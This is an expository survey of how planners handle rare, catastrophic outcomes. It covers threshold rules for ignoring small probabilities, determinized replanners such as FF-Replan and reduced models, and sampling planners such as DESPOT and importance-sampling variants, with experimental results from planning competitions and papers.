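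The modern argument uses cases like the one in Thomas's *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*. A devil offers you a machine that will almost certainly create a number of good lives, then repeatedly offers to multiply that number by ten in exchange for reducing the chance of success by a billionth of 1%. Each trade looks excellent, but after about 23 trillion of them, the chance that the machine works is below 1 in 10^100. Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, concludes from such cases that we should treat very small probabilities as zero "regardless of the utilities" involved. On Kosonen's reading, Nicholas Smith's *Is Evaluative Compositionality a Requirement of Rationality?* (2014) defends the weaker view that a rational agent may ignore very small probabilities but doesn't have to.

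Most of these examples involve tiny chances of enormous gains, and the intuition behind them is that nobody should give up much for such a chance. A planner with a blind spot usually faces a small chance of a large loss instead. Monton's rule disregards utilities, so it excludes unlikely losses as well as unlikely gains. Excluding unlikely losses seems much less intuitive to me, at least when the agent could prevent them with little effort.

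Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020) make this objection precise in *Against the De Minimis Principle*. *De minimis* is the name for the threshold rule in risk analysis. They imagine an analyst who ranks two paints for a playground purely by their health risks. The paints are identical except that one can cause cancer in children with a very rare condition. If the chance that such a child visits the playground is below the threshold, the rule rates the paints as equally good. But the safer paint is at least as good whatever happens, and better if such a child comes, so the rule violates a principle called dominance. Kosonen counts Yoaav Isaacs, who wrote *Probabilities Cannot Be Rationally Neglected* (2016), among the other critics who discuss dominance violations.

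The obvious repair is to use the ignored outcomes as tiebreakers. This gives the right answer for the paints, but Kosonen finds that such a rule still violates dominance in more complicated cases. It also helps a planner little, because exact ties are rare. If the safer paint cost one cent more, the tiebreaker would not apply.

### One risk, many descriptions

Before a planner can compare an outcome's probability with a threshold, someone has to decide what counts as one outcome. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2023), in *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?*, discuss an example from the philosopher Martin Smith. A house has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing asbestos, made up of a 1 in 20,000 chance for each of two types. If risks below 1 in 15,000 can be ignored, a buyer has to take asbestos into account when treating it as a single risk, but can ignore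 both types when considering them separately.

World models make this kind of division routinely. Suppose the sidewalk robot's designer drops every outcome with a probability below 0.01. A slide at low speed has probability 0.02, so it stays in the model. If a more detailed map then divides the street into ten patches, and the robot is equally likely to end up in any of them, each slide has probability 0.002 and all ten disappear. The street is exactly as dangerous as before. (Some versions of the rule compare probability times severity with the threshold, but dividing an outcome into ten parts divides this product by ten as well.)

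*How to discount small probabilities* (Pruss, 2022) shows that ignoring outcomes below a probability threshold can mean ignoring every possible outcome. In its example, a player receives a random whole number of dollars between −1 and some large N. If N is 998, there are 1,000 equally likely results, each with probability 0.001, and the average prize is $498.50. A threshold of 0.005 would exclude all of them.

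Kosonen discusses the reply that outcomes should count as the same if they are equally good or bad. This would recombine the two types of asbestos, and also the ten patches of street if they are equally dangerous. It doesn't help with Pruss's game, in which every result has a different value. *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities* makes a related point about an ideally shaped dart, which has zero chance of hitting any exact point on a board. If each point has its own payoff, any threshold above zero would exclude every outcome.

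Kosonen's tail discounting is a better reply. It orders the possible results from worst to best and ignores a fixed share of the probability at each end. In Pruss's game, ignoring 0.5% at each end removes the five lowest and five highest results, and the average of the rest is still $498.50. Describing the results more finely no longer matters, because the rule uses the total probability at each end. For a safety engineer, though, this is a doubtful improvement, because the rule now consistently ignores the worst results. It ignores a fatal accident with probability 0.001 however anyone describes it.

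Martin Smith's own solution is to replace low probability with abnormality. An outcome is abnormal if it would need a special explanation. Splitting an outcome into more specific ones causes no problem for this rule, since finding either type of asbestos is exactly as abnormal as finding the less abnormal type. Lundgren and Stefánsson reply that severity and abnormality often rise together. Extremely high levels of radon, a radioactive gas, are both more abnormal and more dangerous than ordinary levels, so the rule may lead people to ignore the worst cases. They add that an abnormal outcome can still be quite likely. I expect this to be a serious problem for machines, since nearly every mechanical fault has a special explanation.

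### Small risks that add up

Suppose the robot crosses 50 wet patches in a day and has a 0.02 probability of sliding on each. A planner that ignores outcomes with a probability below 0.05 will leave sliding out of every plan, but the chance of at least one slide that day is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. Buffon's threshold has the same weakness over a longer time. A risk of 1 in 10,000 per day, ignored every day for 40 years, has about a 77% chance of happening at some point.

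Risks also add up across people. In a case Kosonen calls Celebratory Gunfire, someone shoots into the air above a crowd. The bullet has a negligible chance of hitting any particular person, but it will very probably hit someone. Small chances of preventing harm add up too. If an asteroid is approaching and many defense systems each have a tiny chance of stopping it, operators who all ignore tiny chances will do nothing. With 10,000 independent systems that each had a 1 in 2,000 chance, trying them all would succeed more than 99% of the time.

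The natural reply is to apply the threshold to a whole life, or to a whole policy, instead of to each step. For the robot this means limiting the total chance of a slide over all its crossings. The loss bound in the previous section works this way as well, since it depends on the chance of leaving the model at any point in the run. If the designer will ignore at most a 1% chance of a slide in total, the limit for each crossing depends on what the total includes:

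| Period and robots covered | Crossings | Most the designer can ignore per crossing |
|---|---|---|
| One robot, one day | 50 | 1 in 5,000 |
| One robot, five years | 91,250 | About 1 in 9 million |
| 1,000 robots, five years | 91 million | About 1 in 9 billion |

The threshold rule doesn't determine which row is right, and Lundgren and Stefánsson argue that this creates a dilemma. Applied locally, the rule can treat a nearly certain death as negligible, because it divides the risk among many small decisions. Applied globally, it requires a calculation that nobody can do. A regulator assessing a new chemical would have to consider everyone it will ever affect, along with the other chemicals that people are likely to introduce later. I find this second problem less convincing for a robot manufacturer than for a regulator, because the manufacturer usually knows roughly how many robots it will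 sell and how far they will travel. But a manufacturer that does the calculation may find, as in the last row, that it can ignore almost nothing.

Thresholds for whole policies also create a problem over time, because an agent's probabilities change as events unfold. Suppose the robot ignores any outcome with a probability below 0.5%, and driving fast on an urgent delivery carries a 1% chance of a fatal crash. Each morning, there is a 10% chance that an urgent order will arrive. The chance of a crash is then 0.1%, so the robot plans to drive fast if the order comes. Once the order arrives, the chance rises to 1% and the robot chooses to slow down instead. Kosonen shows that agents with such preferences can end up paying for something they could have kept for free. For example, the robot might pay in the morning for a fast lane that it later chooses not to use. It could avoid this by sticking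 to its original plan, but then it would drive fast despite a risk above its own threshold.

### The bounded agent's defense

All these objections hold the threshold rule to a standard of ideal rationality that no real planner can meet. Matthew Adler has suggested that a threshold might be justified because it reduces the effort of making decisions. Lundgren and Stefánsson answer that it no longer saves effort if the agent has to apply it globally, as they think the agent should. Terje Aven and a coauthor have defended the rule as useful in practice, and Stefánsson and Lundgren (2022) continue that exchange in *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?*

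I think the bounded agent's defense shows that planners must leave some outcomes out, but not that probability should decide which ones. The climber's planner would make the right choice if its model included just one more outcome, the fall. A designer with room for only one extra outcome would do better to include a 1% chance of a fatal fall than a 30% chance of dropping a block, but ranking by probability alone would favor the dropped block. A probability threshold works better after a check for dead ends and very harmful outcomes, because it then applies only to outcomes the agent can recover from.

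That check still requires estimates of rare probabilities, and those estimates are often poor. Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* argues that evidence is usually too coarse to give very improbable outcomes a definite probability, and that this is sometimes a good reason to round them down to zero. Suppose the sidewalk robot has made 3,000 fast trips without a slide. At the usual 95% confidence level, that record is compatible with any slide rate from zero to 1 in 1,000. If a slide is as bad as losing 10,000 minutes, the expected loss from sliding is between 0 and 10 minutes per trip, while driving fast saves 5. If the robot rounded the rate down to zero, it would drive fast, even though the evidence doesn't show which speed is better.

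## Experiments with planners that assume one outcome per action

The planner that won the 2004 competition was FF-Replan. Yoon and colleagues, who built it, call it a strawman with obvious shortcomings, and its success surprised them. FF-Replan is a useful test of how much harm deleted outcomes do, because it makes up for them only by replanning. It works in four steps:

1. Before the run starts, FF-Replan converts the problem into one without uncertainty.
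2. FF, a fast planner for such problems, finds a sequence of actions that reaches the goal in the converted problem.
3. FF-Replan works out which state each action should produce and stores the next action for each of those states.
4. It carries out the stored actions. If it ever meets a state that it has not stored, FF makes a new plan from there, using the same converted problem.

The conversion happens only once, so an unexpected outcome never changes the model. A robot that had just slid into the street would replan with a model that still left out sliding.

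The version that won in 2004 keeps only the most likely outcome of each action. The later all-outcomes version treats each outcome as a separate action, so it plans as if it could choose which outcome occurs. It picks only actions that could begin a route to the goal, however unlikely that route is.

Pineda and Zilberstein tested planners on a simulated racetrack, where a car has to reach the finish line in as few moves as possible. In their simulation, a car told to keep its current speed has a small chance of accelerating in any given direction by accident. A planner that treats each possible outcome as a separate action it can choose may therefore plan on never telling the car to accelerate, and rely on a string of accidents to carry it around the track. On three tracks, this kind of planning took between 103% and 127% more moves than the best policy.

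### The competition results

In the 2004 and 2006 competitions, a server simulated the world. It sent the planner the current state, received an action, drew one of the action's outcomes at random and sent back the new state. Each planner had up to 30 trials per problem within a time limit, and in 2004 that limit was 15 minutes for all 30 trials. The organizers scored planners on how many trials reached the goal and how many actions the successful trials took.

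Fourteen of the 20 problems in 2004 involved stacking blocks or delivering boxes, where a failed action costs only time. The likeliest-outcome version succeeded in all 30 trials on 12 of these problems. The all-outcomes version, which Yoon and colleagues tested after the competition, did so on all 14. The results on five of the other problems were much more mixed:

| Problem (2004) | Dead ends? | Likeliest outcome | All outcomes | Best other planner |
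|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat tires, driver can call for a spare | No | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Flat tires, driver can't call | Yes | 7 | 7 | 30 |
| Exploding blocks | Yes | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Tower of Hanoi with risky double moves | Yes | 0 | 11 | 17 |
| Air travel with unreliable actions | No | 0 | 30 | 30 |

The two flat-tire problems come close to a controlled experiment because they are similar except that in one, the driver can get a spare tire anywhere for a penalty. Without that option, a flat tire in the wrong place is a dead end, and both versions of FF-Replan dropped from 30 successes to 7. Another planner succeeded in all 30 trials of the harder problem, so the danger was avoidable. These results fit the theory that the success of replanning depends on whether the agent can recover from a bad outcome.

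The exploding-blocks result is harder to interpret because the nine other planners all scored zero, including those that reasoned explicitly about probabilities. Putting down a block that has not yet detonated can destroy whatever is underneath it. If that is the table or a block the tower needs, the goal can no longer be reached. The best strategy is to put each block down on a spare one until it detonates, and only then build the tower. The likeliest-outcome version has no explosions in its model, so these precautions only add steps to its plans. The all-outcomes version can plan as if it could choose the outcome without an explosion.

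A planner can score zero because it makes bad decisions or because it can't finish planning in time. Several competing planners also scored zero on many ordinary block problems, which suggests that many of them were too slow. FF-Replan's lead was also small. A planner with a 10% chance of success per trial would fail all 30 trials about 4% of the time.

In the air-travel problem, each action takes effect only after a further "complete" step, which has a very low chance of working, so the traveler has to keep trying. The likeliest-outcome rule kept the failure and deleted the success, so in the planner's model the traveler could never arrive. This error is safer than the one in the blocks problem because a designer will notice that the planner can't find any plan. In the blocks problem, the rule deleted the explosions, and the planner still produced a plan that looked fine.

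FF-Replan was not an official entry in 2006, but Yoon and colleagues ran it on the same problems, 15 in each of nine domains. The all-outcomes version had the highest success rate in five domains and the second highest in the other four. It succeeded in an average of 77% of trials across the nine domains, compared with 54% for FPG, the official winner. The likeliest-outcome version averaged 41% and never succeeded in three of the five domains with dead ends. The scores alone don't show whether it ran into the dead ends or, as in air travel, could find no plan.

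Yoon and colleagues then examined why a planner that ignores probabilities had done so well on problems with dead ends. The exploding-blocks problems were much easier than the one in 2004, partly because destroying the table no longer led straight to a dead end. In the flat-tire domain, where the all-outcomes version succeeded in 82% of trials, many problems did not require a careful choice of route. On the problems that did, FF-Replan seems to have been lucky and had no flat tires.

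So the 2006 lead is good evidence that FF-Replan was fast but weak evidence that it could safely ignore the dead ends. Yoon and colleagues concluded that most competition problems did not test the full difficulty of planning under uncertainty. They suggested that organizers use a replanner when designing future problems, to make sure it fails on some of them.

Success rates also hide inefficiency. In a 2006 domain about catching balls, the all-outcomes version needed 588 actions per successful trial on average, and FPG needed 20. (FF-Replan succeeded more than twice as often, so its average may include harder problems.)

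### Planning in several possible futures

One repair is to stop the planner from choosing its luck. In hindsight optimization, the planner samples a set of possible futures in advance, as DESPOT does with its scenarios, and nothing within any one future is uncertain. Yoon, Ruml and colleagues, in *Improving Determinization in Hindsight for Online Probabilistic Planning*, describe how it then chooses an action:

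- For each available action, list the states it could lead to.
- From each of those states, use a fast planner such as FF to find a plan in every sampled future.
- Average the costs of these plans, weight each state by its probability, and take the action with the lowest expected cost.

Bad outcomes now appear about as often as they would in the real world. However, each plan is made with full knowledge of the future it will face, which no real agent has. The difference lies in the order of two operations:

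true cost = minimum over policies of (average cost over futures)

hindsight cost = average over futures of (minimum cost in that future)

With an ideal planner, the hindsight cost can't be higher than the true cost, and it is often lower. Suppose a robot can cross a river by either of two bridges, and each crossing has an independent 10% chance of ending in a fatal slip. In 99% of futures at least one crossing is safe. The planner picks a safe bridge separately for each future, so it gives the bridges a 99% chance of success. The robot has to pick one before it can tell which is safe, so its real chance is 90%. If a third route had a 95% chance, the planner would wrongly prefer the bridges.

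Hindsight optimization is also slow, because the work grows with both the number of actions and the number of futures. To speed it up, Yoon and colleagues first plan from the current state in each future, then evaluate only the actions that begin one of those plans. They note that this can leave out the best action.

In their example, one action always leads to the goal but takes an extra step. Several others each have a 50% chance of reaching the goal immediately and otherwise lead to a dead end. The safe action begins a plan only in futures where every risky action fails. With ten risky actions, this happens in one future in 1,024, so a planner that samples 30 futures has about a 97% chance of never evaluating the safe action. The model still includes the dead ends, but the shortcut creates a blind spot in the search.

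The same paper notes that sampling works badly when an unlikely outcome matters a lot. To fix this, it adds a plan from the all-outcomes model to the sampled ones, which helps in problems like air travel where the only route to the goal is improbable. This would not help with an improbable disaster, because a planner that can choose its outcomes will choose ones that lead to the goal.

### Preparing for surprises in advance

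RFF, the winner of the 2008 competition, is designed to make replanning rare. It begins with a plan from a determinized model and looks for states that the plan doesn't cover but that might occur in the real world. It adds plans for some of these states and repeats until the chance of reaching an uncovered state falls below a threshold. In *Generalizing the Role of Determinization in Probabilistic Planning*, Pineda and Zilberstein (2017) tested RFF with a threshold of 20%.

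This kind of threshold doesn't account for harm, so RFF may stop before it has covered a rare disaster. Even covering the disaster may not be enough, because a plan for what to do after an explosion doesn't prevent it. On ten exploding-blocks problems with 50 attempts each, RFF succeeded 187 times out of 500, the same as the version of FF-Replan that assumes each action's most likely outcome.

Pineda and Zilberstein's own fix is a reduced model that allows a limited number of exceptions, which are outcomes it would normally leave out. Each state includes a counter of the exceptions so far. While the counter is below the limit, every action has all its real outcomes with their real probabilities. Once the counter reaches the limit, the model allows no more exceptions.

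This also changes when the agent replans. After the last allowed exception, the plan still contains one more action. While carrying it out, the agent computes a new plan that covers every state the action might lead to. If the computation finishes in time, the agent never has to pause in a bad state to replan.

On a racetrack with about 35,000 states and three different finish lines, Pineda and Zilberstein compared several reduced models with the full one. The ranges cover the three finish lines:

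| Model | Cost above the best policy | Planning time compared with the full model |
|---|---|---|
| Likeliest outcome only | 19–35% | Under 0.1% |
| Up to two outcomes per action | 14–29% | About 0.1% or less |
| Likeliest outcome, one exception | 2–4% | 0.3–2% |
| Likeliest outcome, three exceptions | Under 1% | 48–119% |

Allowing one exception removed most of the loss and still cut planning time by at least 98%. Allowing three brought little further improvement, and for one finish line planning took longer than with the full model. Adding a second outcome instead of an exception helped much less, and for one finish line it slightly raised the expected cost, from 23.83 to 24.09.

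Allowing one exception helps a lot because the planner then accounts for each single surprise with its true probability. It still misses accidents that require two surprises. If a car is in danger only when its brakes fail and it then skids, a model with one exception includes the brake failure but not the skid that follows. The agent will plan for the skid only after the brakes have failed, when the car may already be going too fast.

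### Choosing which outcome to keep

A determinized model can lead to optimal behavior if it keeps the right outcome. The standard example is triangle tireworld, in which a car has to drive across a triangular road map to one of its corners. Every move can cause a flat tire, and only some places have spares. As Pineda and Zilberstein explain, only one path to the goal has a spare at every stop, and it is not the shortest. Pineda and Zilberstein (2014), in *Planning Under Uncertainty Using Reduced Models*, tried both possible determinizations on ten maps of increasing size, with 100 trials on each:

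| Assumption | Map 1 | Map 2 | Map 3 | Map 4 | Maps 5–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every move causes a flat tire | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 each |
| No move causes a flat tire | 60 | 15 | 4 | 2 | 0 each |

A flat tire was the less likely outcome of each move, with a probability of 40%. A planner that assumes a flat after every move needs a spare at every stop, so it takes the only safe path. This false assumption produces the best policy on maps of any size. A planner that assumes no flats takes a shorter path, where the risk of getting stuck grows with the path's length.

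Pineda and Zilberstein conclude that no simple rule picks the right outcome in every domain. They found that always keeping the worst outcome works badly on the racetrack. The same rule would be useless in air travel, where the worst outcome is that nothing happens.

In their later work, a program chooses the determinization instead. It tries every determinization of a domain on a small problem and simulates each one with the true probabilities. It keeps the one that succeeds most often, using cost to break ties, and applies it to larger problems. Finding a determinization and solving the small problem with it took about two minutes at most. The program learned to assume flat tires for triangle tireworld and success for air travel. For exploding blocks, it learned a mixture in which blocks always explode when the robot puts them on the table but never when it puts them on another block.

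These learned models did well where one assumption could capture the danger. In air travel, the learned model succeeded in every attempt, while the likeliest-outcome version failed almost every time. With exploding blocks, the learned determinization alone had any success on only three of the ten problems. Pineda and Zilberstein got better results by combining it with exceptions:

| Planner | Successes out of 500, exploding blocks |
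|---|---|
| FF-Replan, likeliest outcome | 187 |
| RFF | 187 |
| FF-Replan, all outcomes | 200 |
| Learned model, one exception | 214 |
| SSiPP (full detail for the next few steps) | 250 |
| Learned model, three exceptions | 252 |

The researchers reported the best result from four settings of their own planner, so its lead of two successes over SSiPP is not good evidence that it is the better planner. The improvement over the simpler planners is large, but even the best planner failed about half the time.

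The version of FF-Replan that assumes the most likely outcome also did well on triangle tireworld in this comparison, with a 100% success rate. In these problems a flat tire had a probability of exactly 50%, so neither outcome was more likely, and the program happened to break the tie in favor of flats. Pineda and Zilberstein note that the success rate would have been much lower if it had broken the tie the other way.

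The learning method avoids such accidents only if the simulator it learns from includes the danger. If nobody had included flat tires in the simulator, every candidate would have looked safe. The method also assumes that small and large problems in a domain share the same structure, which was true of these benchmarks. A hazard that appeared only in the larger problems would not affect which candidate the method chooses.

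### Adding detail on the way to danger

Saisubramanian and Zilberstein tested safety more directly. They count a negative side effect each time the agent has to replan in an unsafe state. More exactly, a state counts if all of these are true:

- In the full model, some action can lead to it.
- The reduced model leaves that outcome out.
- The user has marked it as a state where the agent should not stop to plan.

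The full model has no negative side effects under this definition because it leaves nothing out. An agent that took a known risk and slid into the street with a plan ready would also score zero. The count therefore measures how often the agent is unprepared for an outcome, not how much damage it does.

The proposed solution, the 0/1 reduced model, gives each action in each state either one outcome or all of them. To decide which, the program takes short random walks through the problem, solves the small pieces it finds, and uses the results to estimate the chance of reaching an unsafe state from each state. The model keeps every outcome in states where that chance is at least 25%, and only the most likely outcome in the rest.

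The experiments covered three domains, with 100 trials of each method. In the first, an electric car buys and sells power while parked, and it is in an unsafe state if it can no longer reach the charge its owner needs before leaving. The second was a racetrack with walls and potholes. The third was a sailing problem with changing winds, where the unsafe states involved things like heading away from the goal. Here are the average numbers of negative side effects in six of the 16 test cases:

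| Test case | Likeliest outcome | 0/1 model | Two outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car charging, reward function 1 | 12.91 | 0 | 7.16 |
| Racetrack-Square-5 | 21.20 | 9.03 | 16.30 |
| Racetrack-Ring-5 | 26.20 | 17.00 | 11.58 |
| Sailing-20(C) | 51.4 | 0 | 30.26 |
| Sailing-40(C) | 13.51 | 9.88 | 15.98 |
| Sailing-40(M) | 9.59 | 1.11 | 33.15 |

The 0/1 model had the fewest side effects, or tied for the fewest, in 14 of the 16 cases, and it kept most of the time savings. On Sailing-20(C), it planned 86% faster than the full model, compared with 93% for the likeliest-outcome model. Both models saved less time on car charging, with savings of 21% to 46% for the 0/1 model and 31% to 56% for the likeliest-outcome model. The cost of the 0/1 model's plans was at most 17% above the optimum, compared with as much as 88% for the likeliest-outcome model.

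The success of the 0/1 model depends on where it puts the extra detail. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein argue that the detail belongs in the states that lead to unsafe states, and that using the full model in the unsafe states themselves doesn't solve the problem. For example, the sidewalk robot's model has to include slides when the robot chooses its speed, and a perfect model of the street doesn't help with that choice. Their results support this reasoning, although they didn't test the full model in the unsafe states as a comparison.

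Keeping a second outcome for every action, regardless of location, was less reliable. It usually reduced side effects but increased them in two of the six sailing cases. On Sailing-40(M), side effects more than tripled, from 9.59 to 33.15, while the extra cost relative to the best policy fell from 66% to 38%. A designer who looked only at cost would have thought the larger model was a clear improvement.

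The paper doesn't explain this result. The second outcome may have made a new route look attractive while the model still omitted that route's hazards. A slightly better model doesn't necessarily lead to better choices, because one added outcome can change the whole plan. Designers should therefore repeat safety tests each time they add outcomes to a reduced model.

The 25% cutoff limits what these experiments can show about rare dangers. Suppose the sidewalk robot has one fast step left in its trip, with a 10% risk of a slide. The chance of reaching the street is below the cutoff, so the 0/1 model would leave the slide out. With three fast steps left, the risk would be 27% and the model would include it. The model would almost never include a danger with a probability of one in a thousand, however bad it was. A designer could lower the cutoff, but the model would then need full detail in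 more places and would lose some of its speed.

A hundred trials were too few to test for such rare dangers. A method with no side effects in 100 trials could still have a true side-effect rate as high as about 3%. Side effects were far more common in these experiments, where the most-likely-outcome model averaged between 9 and 53.

A more basic limit of all the experiments described here is that the simulator used the full model's probabilities. The full model therefore had nothing missing, and the tests measured only what planners lose by deleting known outcomes. Even the car-charging tests, which used four months of real charging records from a university campus, relied on assumed probabilities for when owners would announce their departure. On a real street, the full model would leave out some outcomes, so a planner that used all of it could still encounter one it had not planned for.

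The 0/1 model also depends on the user's list of unsafe features. If the user omits a hazard, that hazard doesn't trigger the program to add detail on the way to it, and the agent's encounters with it don't count as side effects. An incomplete list would therefore make the agent less safe without worsening its score. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein propose that future systems learn to identify risks automatically, for example from human demonstrations.

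## Experiments with planners that sample possible futures

Planners that sample random futures can miss or overstate a rare hazard, even when their model includes it. Researchers have measured how much harm this does and tried to reduce it by changing which futures the planner simulates or how heavily it weights the bad ones.

### How random futures become a plan

DESPOT's search tree branches on every action the agent could take, but only on the observations that occur in at least one of its K scenarios. According to Ye and colleagues, with A actions, Z possible observations and D steps, the full tree grows like (A × Z)^D and DESPOT's like A^D × K. For four actions, ten observations, five steps and 500 scenarios, these formulas give about 102 million for the full tree and 512,000 for DESPOT's.

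Unlike hindsight optimization, DESPOT looks for a single policy for all its sampled futures, so its plan can't depend on knowing in advance what will happen. A policy with enough branches can still fit the sample too closely by exploiting coincidences in the 500 futures, so DESPOT subtracts a small penalty for every decision point in the policy.

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) draws its futures as it goes, repeating four steps:

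1. Starting from the current state, follow the tree by taking the action with the highest score at each state.
2. At the edge of the tree, add a new state.
3. Simulate one random future from there, using some simple default policy.
4. Add the result to the running average of every action along the path.

The standard rule for the scores, called UCB1, is

score of action i = average return of i + c × √(ln n / n_i)

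where n is the number of simulations that have passed through the state and n_i is the number that took action i. The second term favors actions that the search has rarely tried, and c controls how strongly. *Planning Task Shielding* (2026) gives √2 as the typical value of c when returns lie between 0 and 1. A wider range of returns needs a larger c, so a possible catastrophe changes the right setting for the whole search.

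Sampling errors cancel over many plans but not within a single plan, and *Monte Carlo Motion Planning for Robot Trajectory Optimization Under Uncertainty* (2015) shows how large they are in that case. If an event has a small probability p, an estimate of p from m samples has a typical relative error of about 1/√(mp). With 500 samples and an event of probability 0.001, the typical error is 141% of the true value. Reducing it to 10% takes 100,000 samples.

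### Tree search with a rare catastrophe

*Heuristics for Planning with Rare Catastrophic Events* (Kim, Gur and Kochenderfer, 2017) starts with a two-armed bandit, a small problem in which an agent chooses between two actions 10,000 times. The better action usually brings a penalty of about 30, and the other about 70. The calm version has no other outcomes, but in the dangerous version each action also has a 10% chance of a penalty of 1,000.

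UCB1 with c set to 50 works well in the calm version. In the dangerous version, it chose the better arm only about 60% of the time, which is close to chance. Setting c to 400 suits the dangerous version but slows learning in the calm one.

One early disaster can make the search neglect the better arm. Suppose it has tried each arm five times, and one of the five tries of the better arm was a disaster. That arm's average cost is then 224, although its true average is 127. If the other arm's average is at its true value of 163, UCB1 with c at 50 won't try the better arm again for more than 3,000 plays. With c at 400, it returns to that arm after four more plays.

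Both arms carry the same risk of disaster, so a planner whose model left out disasters would have picked the better arm every time. Including disasters hurt the planner's choices only by making its averages noisy. Adding a rare catastrophe to a simulator without changing the search can therefore make the planner's decisions worse.

Kim and colleagues tested three remedies. The first, adaptive UCB, runs two versions of the rule, one with a small c and one with a large c, and learns which gets higher returns at each point in the tree. The second changes Thompson sampling, which draws a plausible value for each action based on the search results so far and takes the action with the best draw. In the new version, the planner treats ordinary and catastrophic returns as separate groups and estimates how often each occurs, so one disaster no longer distorts its estimate of ordinary returns. The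 third, splitting, copies any simulated future that comes close to a disaster and continues each copy separately, which gives the search more data on dangerous situations.

Across a wide range of two-armed problems, adaptive UCB beat both ordinary UCB1 and ordinary Thompson sampling in 73% of settings, and the two-group version of Thompson sampling did so in 78%.

In the next test, a rover crosses a 7-by-5 grid with mines in about a tenth of the cells. Each mine has up to a 10% chance of exploding when the rover enters its cell. An explosion carries a penalty of 10,000, while ordinary moves carry penalties of around 10 to 110. UCB1 tuned for ordinary penalties stayed far from the best result even with the largest computing budget. The other methods all reached similar results given enough simulations, and the first two remedies did best when there were few simulations.

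In the last test, one of five unmanned aircraft loses its GPS signal and needs a new route. It earns 100 for each waypoint and loses 10,000 if it comes too close to another aircraft. The second column compares each rule with the mean of all six, and the third gives the further gain from adding splitting:

| Selection rule | Return compared with the mean | Gain from splitting |
|---|---|---|
| UCB1, c = 100 | −72% | 7% |
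| UCB1, c = 10,000 | +17% | 8% |
| UCB1, best single c | +18% | Not tested |
| Adaptive UCB | +24% | 16% |
| Thompson sampling | −15% | 2% |
| Thompson sampling, two groups | +28% | 12% |

Splitting added at most 10% to the computing time. The returns combine waypoints and near-collisions, and Kim and colleagues don't report near-collisions separately, so the table doesn't show how much safer the aircraft became. The remedies also depend on what the designers already knew. They gave the two-group method a catastrophe penalty of about 10,000, and they set the splitting method to make copies when another aircraft came within 500 feet and again within 200 feet.

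### Simulating the dangerous futures more often

Importance sampling deliberately draws dangerous futures more often than they would really occur, then corrects for this in the average. If p(s) is the true probability of a future s and q(s) is the probability with which the planner draws it, the estimate from n draws is

estimate = (1/n) × Σ f(s) × p(s)/q(s)

where f(s) is the return or cost of that future. The ratio p/q is the future's weight. A future drawn ten times too often counts one tenth as much.

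In the earlier case, the sidewalk robot slides with probability 0.001 at high speed and each slide counts as 100,000 minutes, so slides add 100 minutes to the average fast trip. Suppose the planner simulates 100 fast trips but forces a slide in half of them. It then weights each of the 50 or so slides by 0.001/0.5, or 0.002, so each counts as 200 minutes. The estimate is 50 × 200/100, or 100 minutes, with a typical error of about 10. Plain sampling with 100 trips has a typical error of about 316 minutes and would need about 100,000 trips to bring that down to 10.

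Luo, Bai and colleagues (2016), in *Importance Sampling for Online Planning under Uncertainty*, added this method to DESPOT and called the result IS-DESPOT. Their program learns q in advance from 50,000 simulated runs per task. It groups states by a few features that the designers choose, such as distance to the nearest mine, and records the total reward that followed each state. States then get extra samples if their later rewards were large on average (positive or negative) or varied a lot.

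The tests gave each planner one second per step. DESPOT and IS-DESPOT used 500 scenarios, or 100 for Pocman, a version of the game Pac-Man in which the player can't see the whole maze. POMCP is a form of MCTS for agents that can't observe the whole state. The normalized version of IS-DESPOT divides by the sum of the weights, which introduces a small bias but often reduces noise. The table gives average total reward, with later rewards counting slightly less:

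| Task | POMCP | DESPOT | IS-DESPOT | IS-DESPOT, normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger behind one of two doors | −5.60 | −2.20 | 3.70 | 3.75 |
| Aircraft avoiding an obstacle | −4.19 | −1.05 | −0.87 | −0.44 |
| Clearing landmines | −17.11 | −11.09 | −3.45 | −3.69 |
| Collecting rock samples | 15.32 | 18.37 | 18.30 | 18.68 |
| Pocman | 294.16 | 317.90 | 315.13 | 326.92 |

The first three tasks contain rare states with severe penalties, and the largest gains came in two of them, the tiger and landmine tasks. Luo and colleagues found that the gain in the landmine task came from fewer explosions. Importance sampling made almost no difference in the rock-collecting task, which has no rare disaster.

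In the tiger task, a simple example, the tiger is behind the left-hand door 99% of the time. Opening the door without the tiger earns a reward of 10, but opening the right-hand door when the tiger is there brings a penalty of 10,000. The agent can also listen, for a penalty of 1, and hears the tiger on the correct side 85% of the time. IS-DESPOT put the tiger on the right in 60% of its samples and came close to the best possible policy with only 32 scenarios, while DESPOT still did worse than IS-DESPOT with 500.

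DESPOT probably falls short because the danger becomes rarer as the agent gathers evidence. When the chance that the tiger is on the right is 1%, 500 scenarios almost always include some with it there. After the agent hears the tiger on the left, that chance falls to about 0.18%, and about 41% of the time none of the 500 scenarios will have the tiger on the right. The planner will then open the right door, even though doing so loses about 8 on average.

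In the longer 2019 version of the paper, Luo and colleagues also tested a small self-driving vehicle among pedestrians on a university plaza. They wrote q by hand after studying near-collisions from earlier runs with DESPOT. The main causes were pedestrians who suddenly changed direction, brakes that failed several times in a row, and distracted people who walked into the vehicle. They then staged a scene in which a pedestrian heads for a shop and abruptly turns toward a garage. DESPOT had almost no samples of the turn, so it accelerated and had to make an emergency stop. IS-DESPOT held its speed and slowed down in time.

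One staged scene is weak evidence, so Luo and colleagues also ran 15,000 simulated trials with each planner. IS-DESPOT had a collision rate nearly four times lower, with similar travel times. All the rates were below 0.1%, so each planner had fewer than 15 collisions and the exact ratio is uncertain. Raising the penalty for a collision hardly reduced the collision rate. This would be expected if the planner's samples often contained no collisions, because the penalty would then have no effect on the plan.

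Luo and colleagues also prove a bound on how far a policy's real value can fall below its estimate. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the error term in the bound is

R × W × (size of the policy) / K

R is the range of rewards at a single step, W is the largest possible weight of a simulated future, and K is the number of scenarios. If a catastrophe makes the reward range a hundred times wider, the planner needs roughly a hundred times as many scenarios for the same guarantee.

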